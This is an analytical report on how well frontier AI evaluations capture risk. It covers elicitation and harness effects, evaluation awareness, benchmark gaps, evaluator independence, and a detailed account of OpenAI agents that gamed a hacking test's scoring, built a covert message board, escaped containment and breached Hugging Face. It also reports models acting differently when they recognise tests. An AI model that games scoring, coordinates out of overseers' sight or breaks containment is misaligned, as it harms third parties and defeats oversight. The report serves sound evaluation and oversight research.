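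By December 2025, AISI was reporting success rates of more than 60% for two leading models, but it still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Both can be true because a model has to complete every stage of a real attempt. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The stages where it fails most often matter most, so an average across tasks can make a model look closer to escaping than it is.

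Those results are now about a year old, and models have become far better at breaking into computers since then. METR's Frontier Risk Report considered it plausible that an agent could start running unnoticed inside an AI company. Such an agent would not need to pass an identity check or pay for a server, so a test designed around escape to the outside world could miss the easier route of staying on the developer's own machines.

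## Do models show in tests what they can do?

A test can misrepresent a model in two ways. The tester may fail to bring out an ability the model has, which makes the score too low, or the model may recognise the test and behave differently than it would with a real user. The first problem can be very large. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score on one benchmark rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when the testers changed only the software around it. The second problem is harder to measure. Leading models can clearly recognise many tests, but studies disagree about how much this changes their behaviour.

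### Drawing out a model's ability

How well testers can draw out an agent's abilities depends heavily on scaffolding, the program that carries out the agent's commands, returns the results and manages the record of its work. Testers can also allow the model more attempts or train it further, either to make it better at following instructions and using tools or to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

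METR (2024) measured how much some of these factors matter by testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. With simple scaffolding, the model completed 5% of them before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30%, about as large a gain as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

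METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well as an agent. METR could retrain GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which limited what it could try. But testers can easily make a model look less capable by accident. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent, though all three used the same model.

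### METR's guidelines

In the elicitation guidelines it published alongside this experiment, METR (2024) asks testers to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. METR gives three reasons for not just testing the model as it is. Someone might steal the model and retrain it, many users will try many different prompts, and a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

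The tester first improves the set-up on practice tasks, then runs the model on a separate set. Someone reads every failed attempt and sorts the failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures are easy to fix and reveal nothing about ability. The model refuses on ethical grounds, for example, or a bug cuts off its instructions. The tester fixes the problem and runs the task again, or counts the attempt as a success.
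- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The tester tries to reduce these on the practice tasks but leaves any that remain in the final score.
- Tradeoffs are failures where the fix for one task would cause trouble on another. A model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. The tester can fix these in the final test, or work on them in practice and accept whatever is left.

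The final score depends on this sorting, so METR suggests that a third party check the sorting by reading the transcripts. METR also says that failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and that occasional success on very hard ones may mean the model can guess the answer. If the score falls significantly after the tester removes or repeats attempts, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. The margin is an allowance for improvements that the developer, a user or a thief might make later. With a margin of ten points and a threshold of 50%, a model that scored 42% would count as reaching the threshold. The protocol that accompanies the guidelines, also by METR (2024), ties the size of the margin to the developer's plans. For instance,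 a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to allow for the retraining that anyone could then do.

METR suggests checking these declarations afterwards by asking another team to beat the score. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way, and it described the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra with two harnesses, or scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves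 the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

The scores that ARC Prize put first, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. The full results separate the two:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
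| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher using the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher scores.

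OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

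Much of this gap looks like spurious failure under METR's guidelines, because changing the settings was enough to remove it. The gap is also far larger than the eight points METR gained on GPT-4, so a safety margin based on that experiment would have been much too small here.

Comparing scores from different harnesses reveals little about progress. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web made the same comparison, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still a dramatic improvement.

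### Which score a regulator should use

ARC Prize publishes both scores because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. But a regulator worried about danger needs to know what a model could do for people who want to misuse it, and they have no reason to limit themselves to the Standard harness.

If the worry is misuse by customers, the Provider Adapter gives the more accurate result. OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and offers them to other companies through its API. A regulator that relied on the 62.7% would underestimate what a paying customer could already do. Some customers would give the model more than these two features. In another harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers, planners and other tools for individual games.

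Neither score would be enough to assess the risk from a thief who steals the model's weights. The thief could retrain the model and remove its refusals, so the tester would need to do the same and then add a margin for what the thief might discover later. If the risk is that the model acts against its developer, the relevant set-up is the most powerful one that staff give it inside the company.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* generalises this approach by having the developer test with stand-ins at least as dangerous as the people and models it does not trust. This is hardest for models with openly released weights, because no team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Redwood suggests that developers forecast how much a model might improve after release and keep monitoring its capabilities.

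Guidance could therefore ask for both kinds of score. Readers would use the score under common conditions to compare models, and the highest score a plausible attacker could reach to check a model against a danger threshold.

### Measuring whether models notice a test

Better elicitation does not help if a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Researchers look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking the model about it, reading its reasoning or examining its internal activity.

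Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognise tests in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and agents' work and asked which came from tests. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by researchers at AISI and the research programme LASR Labs, reports that the best result in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work.

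Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 records. They asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether it seemed to come from someone with a genuine need. If four of the five answers pointed to a test, the record scored 0.8. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best among each company's models.

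This measurement needs careful elicitation too. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using the same set for all of them lowered some results by up to 0.08. The records also carried traces of the style of the models that produced them. In one experiment, every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's records as most like real use, so a model that appeared to recognise tests could partly have been recognising a style.

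Asking a model directly also tells it what to look for, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

Reading a model's reasoning shows what it brings up without being asked. Apollo Research and OpenAI compared early and late versions of an experimental OpenAI model from the same training run. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. The training was meant to make the model more capable, so awareness can grow even when nobody is trying to teach it. Some of the training intended to make o3 behave better at least doubled its evaluation awareness, which makes its good behaviour afterwards harder to interpret.

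The rate depends heavily on the test, so a single figure for a model means little unless the tester also names the test. Li and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic's system card, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A forum post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, gives 10% to 15% for the same model in audits of its behaviour, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition.

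OpenAI's system card for Astra uses a broader measure, "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Astra metagamed in at least half its runs on the test with a tempting out-of-bounds target, according to a critical forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*. Astra never went after the target in that test. The metagaming figure is not directly comparable with the 20.6%, because a model can think about grading without concluding that it is in a test.

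A model can also detect a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found in each a pattern that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would. These models are much smaller than Astra, but the result is a good reason not to treat the lack of such signs as proof that a model hasn't detected a test.

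### Whether noticing changes behaviour

A model that notices it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. OpenAI's revised system card for Astra uses the term "oversight gaming" only when a model acts on its thoughts about grading in a way that undermines the result.

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter only that awareness. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the model's reasoning. According to Hobbhahn, covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed thoughts about being in a test and less common when they inserted such thoughts. This is the most direct evidence that a model can look more trustworthy in a test than it is.

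Other experiments gave less clear results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of them. Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering models' internal activity changed behaviour relevant to safety, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Knecht and colleagues found that adding statements about testing to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

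Some of the disagreement may come from the researchers' choice of models and behaviours. Knecht's method might also miss part of the effect. If what a model writes is only loosely connected to what it has recognised, as Heidari and colleagues found, deleting a sentence may leave the recognition in place. The evidence supports the claim that awareness sometimes changes behaviour, but it doesn't support a standard correction that testers could apply to scores.

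Even the direction of the error can be uncertain. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. Both effects may have influenced Astra's results. It may have ignored OpenAI's tempting target partly because it suspected a trap, and attacked out-of-bounds targets in AISI's simulation partly because it thought they weren't real. If so, neither test shows what Astra would do on a live network.

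A model's awareness that it is being tested is usually a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a well-defended server has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. Awareness can still distort a capability score if the model uses it to cheat, and Sol's exploitation of METR's scoring showed that this can happen. Models can also underperform deliberately, so METR suggests trying the whole test procedure on a model trained to hide its ability until it sees a password.

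### What developers and outsiders can each find

Developers can usually elicit more capability from a model than outside testers can, because they can retrain it and choose the settings that suit it. Outside testers often have days rather than weeks, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers may also not know which settings matter. OpenAI says a generic harness discarded its models' reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, as had happened on at least one earlier public benchmark.

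A developer has a reason to give up early on raising its model's score, because a higher score may oblige it to add expensive protections. An outside team that tries to beat the developer's score, as METR recommends, could reveal that the developer didn't try hard enough. The team would need to start from the developer's best set-up, or it would spend its few days rebuilding what the developer already has.

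Developers also have better tools for detecting altered behaviour. They can examine the model's internal activity and build tests from real work. OpenAI's large simulation of coding tasks used jobs from inside the company, which should look less artificial than an invented scenario. But the style of the model that did the original work can affect how test-like a replay seems, as Li and colleagues found even after replacing up to the last nine messages of real conversations.

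Outsiders can contribute scenarios that the developer has not used in training, and they have less to lose by rejecting a reassuring result. Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model showed strong evaluation awareness. More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the model might have recognised them too.

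Hua and colleagues trained a model to write its code differently in tests and in real use, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside testers generally cannot make this adjustment to a closed model, but they could write the scenarios and ask the developer to run each one with and without it. A large difference between the runs would be a reason to distrust the unadjusted result.

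## Which dangers the tests cover

Premise 3 is that established outside tests cover the dangers that matter. This is closer to the truth for what a single model can do than for how models behave in groups or inside the company that made them. Outsiders have built tests for hacking, biology, AI research and self-replication, but they usually test agents one at a time, shortly before release, and from only a few developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working in a large group, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

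Coverage depends on which dangers outsiders test for, which models they get to test, and when and in what settings they test them. A gap in any of these can leave a danger untested. For example, even an excellent hacking test won't help if nobody runs it on the model that does the hacking.

### What common benchmarks leave out

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that can contribute to severe risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted how many questions in common benchmarks relate to each. They chose five benchmarks from those reported in the public documents of five large developers, excluding any that only measure coding or mathematics. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

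A language model sorted the questions. To choose the model, experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the researchers compared these labels with those of three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It then labelled the whole collection, sometimes assigning a question to several categories.

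On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. Only 31 questions in the whole collection were about hacking, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five about autonomy. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination between them.

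Prandi and colleagues counted 844 questions, or 0.4%, towards the risk of losing control of AI. All but 31 of these came under "misalignment", and most of those were philosophy exam questions that tested knowledge of ethical theories.

The high counts are less reliable than the zeros. A wrong answer to almost any factual question could count as a hallucination. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as measuring a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for a set of difficult academic questions. Errors like these overstate what the benchmarks cover, so the real gaps are probably larger.

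The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. The survey of developers' documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on SWE-bench and a SecureBio test, but the study's six benchmarks include neither. Adding them would have raised the counts for biology and perhaps autonomy. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that METR, Apollo and others do specialised work, often in confidence, and reply that this work is not part of any standard public system of accountability. That is a fair complaint, but it means the study shows a gap in common benchmarks rather than a complete absence of tests for these dangers.

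### What specialised tests have added

Specialised outside tests now reach most of the categories that Prandi and colleagues found empty or nearly so:

| Danger | Questions in the six benchmarks | Specialised outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 31 | AISI's simulated networks; Irregular's challenges |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | SecureBio's biology tests; AISI's chemical and biological tests |
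| Autonomy | 5 | METR's time horizon |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | AISI's RepliBench, for self-replication |
| Automated AI research | 0 | METR's research tasks |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | Apollo's tests of scheming; AISI's tests of how readable and controllable a model's reasoning is |
| Collusion or conflict between AI systems | 0 | Little established testing |

Coverage is less even than it looks in the table. For example, the biology tests do not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, so governments may test for those dangers without publishing the results.

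Some dangers are also hard to measure with a score. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of it. A review like this can examine a developer's whole argument, but evaluators can't simply rerun it on the next model as they could a benchmark.

The biggest remaining gap is in testing groups of agents, which METR's time-horizon tasks leave out. Groups are also harder to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents.

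### Whose models outsiders test

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reports that CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. NIST says that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and that experts from other agencies may take part.

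These five companies make many of the leading models, but Meta is not among them. CAISI's agreements cover only government testing, so other outside evaluators have to arrange their own access. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess their internal models, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through.

Outsiders can test models with openly released weights without the developer's permission, but usually only after the public release. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found it closer to GPT-5,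 which was about eight months old.

The difference came mainly from the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones V4 did badly on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly.

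To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. Here the models are the students:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

In this formula, p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where V4 has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

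The evaluation covered few dangers directly. Its science benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether someone could use the model's help to make a weapon. None of the nine benchmarks measures whether V4 refuses dangerous requests or deceives its users. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reported on security and censorship.

The eight-month lag gives regulators some indirect coverage of Chinese models. If outside testers find a dangerous skill in a leading American model, regulators can expect an open-weight Chinese model to acquire it within a year or so. But the lag is an average across five fields, so a particular skill could arrive much sooner. Tests of an American model also reveal little about a Chinese model's refusals and habits, because these depend on how each developer trained its model.

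### What tests before release miss

An outsider who tests a model through an API shortly before release learns little about how the developer uses the model internally. Agents there may have access to valuable systems and run without the safeguards that customers get. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and how well its models behave from training onwards.

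Safeguards can greatly change how a model behaves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while attempting a hacking task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A test run in the setting customers use could therefore badly underestimate the danger on OpenAI's own research network, even if it is accurate for customers.

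Behaviour also changes during training. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the incident, unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training progressed, so a test of an early version would have understated the problem. After release, the developer may change a model's safeguards, and customers may connect it to better tools. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly so that evaluators can track such changes and check that earlier fixes still work.

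### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves.

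Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They turned a service on OpenAI's research network into a message board and also used it to reach the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using login credentials they found exposed online and some previously unknown software flaws. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

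The agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. Most already had the answers but expected the scoring program to check whether they had obtained them honestly. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### Whether a standard test would have warned of it

Existing tests had already shown that agents could hack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 as High for hacking. Those tests did not measure how much more agents could do together. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This was often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

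A test of one agent can mislead because it does not measure what the agent could do with help from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Yet Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, where they reproduced an attack and copied some private data. Hugging Face may have been an easier target than Zero Energy, but the Sol agents could also build on discoveries by agents running the internal model.

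Repeating a test with one agent would not have solved this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them started the main message board. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. An agent tested alone has no group to join, so even a hundred separate tests could easily have missed the behaviour.

The best warning from a standard test came by accident, when Sol cheated on METR's time-horizon tasks in June. Some of the cheating revealed how METR would score the model, and a month later agents went much further to get the same kind of information. A regulator that asked only for the time horizon would have missed the cheating, which was evidence of a dangerous propensity.

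METR came closer to predicting the incident in its broader assessment of internal agents, which found it plausible that they could start running unnoticed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could not yet have made such a "rogue deployment" very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

METR's assessment period ended on 16 March, and OpenAI began the relevant training runs in May and June, so METR could not have examined the model that did most of the hacking. METR tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026. The three outside investigators were among those who knew this evidence best, yet one of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

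### Failing to foresee and failing to contain

By early July, OpenAI did not need a test to predict that its agents could break out, because they had already done it. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the main finding is that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- On 8 May, an agent in training tried to break through a restriction to reach files it needed for an impossible task.
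- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this activity and the message board.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the service behind the message board. They took it offline and blocked the known routes.
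- On 7 July, hacking tests resumed. The next day, agents reached the internet again.

This was mainly a failure of containment and response. OpenAI had tools for reading its models' reasoning and flagging dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June they let the run continue.

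Better foresight would still have helped, because a developer decides how strongly to contain a model partly by estimating what it can do. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It had not planned for agents pooling their discoveries and finding unknown flaws in the service that supplied their software. According to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

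OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For models of Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other tool use. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A capability or autonomy test of the model cannot show whether staff will follow that rule. Someone has to examine the company's alerts and how staff responded to them. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments that would include checking whether staff review and escalate warnings properly. An evaluator doing this in late June could have questioned the decision to let the run continue, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

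## Independence and access of outside evaluators

Premise 4 is that outside evaluators can learn what they need from a developer without losing their independence. By late 2026, some evaluators had reached independent conclusions, but the evidence behind those conclusions was much less independent. In its November study at Anthropic, for example, METR reached less reassuring findings than the company had, but Anthropic had invited METR, and readers could not see most of its best evidence. OpenAI promised its evaluators similar access in September and then gave them less.

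### Who pays, selects, asks and publishes

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who selects it, who sets its questions and who decides what it may publish. A nonprofit may refuse all payment from a developer and still need the developer's permission to publish. Independence therefore depends more on the particular arrangement than on the organisation. SecureBio is reviewing the biology and chemistry chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator, where evaluators must get approval to publish. METR is in the highest tier and needs no approval.

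Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence more narrowly. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out an obvious interest in the result, but the company can still pick the qualified evaluator it expects to be most sympathetic.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has also written a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example, he imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his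 sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluator with money from the charity of the company's first investor. During an evaluation, the company offers him a job at four times his salary.

The Forum could close most of these gaps with ordinary rules, such as a waiting period between jobs and a ban on discussing jobs during an evaluation. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may be lenient in the hope of being invited back. This is harder to address because disclosure would not remove the motive.

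### Four hard cases

A rival company can meet the conditions on payment and publication and still be a poor judge. OpenAI said its 2025 exchange of tests with Anthropic supported accountable and transparent evaluation. But a company may win customers if its rival looks unsafe, or it may go easy on a rival that is about to publish a report about it. The definition must therefore also require that the evaluator have no stake in the result. AEF-1 is weak here too, since Bak-Coleman notes that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar control by one.

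Accenture does not compete with Anthropic to build frontier models, but Anthropic selected it as an evaluator and pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic, in announcing the arrangement, acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law and professional standards limit what a company and its auditor can agree to. Embedded AI evaluation had no such standards. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators that are new to it. On those terms, a contractor's praise would add little to Anthropic's own account, though its criticism would be worth taking seriously.

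Government institutes do better because taxpayers fund them and they choose their own tests. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that jailbreaks could get it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. But the institutes had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a company that expected a damaging result could decline next time. A government may also have its own interests, such as promoting its country's AI industry. Of the four questions, a government institute that tests by voluntary agreement fails only the one on selection.

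Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, is the least independent case. OpenAI calls it one of four independent assessors, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who also writes as thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. This refusal may well mean that Goodfire values its independence. Still, an evaluator that reports mainly to the developer usefully helps it improve its models but does not give the public a check on the developer. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, which outsiders can then judge.

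### What different levels of access allow

An evaluator can be perfectly independent and know too little to say anything useful. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues separate access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator has. They combine the first two into three access levels:

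- At Access Level 1, the evaluator has "black-box" access, sending the model requests and reading its answers, with minimal information about it. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure may only reflect a refusal or an unsuitable setting.
- At Access Level 2, the evaluator has partial, or "grey-box", access to the model's workings and substantial information about it. The evaluator can rule out more of the trivial reasons for failure, so a low score becomes better evidence that the ability is missing.
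- At Access Level 3, the evaluator has "white-box" access to the model's internals, with comprehensive information. The evaluator can then look for signs that the model recognised the test or held back.

These levels describe access to a model, and an evaluator can have extensive access to a company without reaching the highest one. METR's team at Anthropic has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but it cannot access model architecture. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire is the one that analyses model internals. It may therefore have the deepest view of OpenAI's models, but it is also the one whose work is aimed mainly at OpenAI.

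In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit as a whole by how much confidence it can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with limited access to inside information, much like the outside tests that developers already commission. The auditor can report how a system performed but has to trust the company about most of what lies behind that performance. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach Level 2 soon. At that level, the auditor gets more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and could judge whether the company's practices match its claims.

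The two highest levels move towards continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Level 4 assurance would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. A company that controls what an auditor sees can mislead the auditor by leaving something out, and none of the embedded arrangements of 2026 appears to protect against a developer determined to do that. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to Level 2, while most of OpenAI's pilots examine a few agreed questions and are closer to Level 1 in breadth.

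### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have editorial independence. Yet on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

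Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not cover all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened, and a week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR.

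Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators differ in access and freedom to publish. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge in public. METR, the only third-tier evaluator, has similar publication rights, as well as company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

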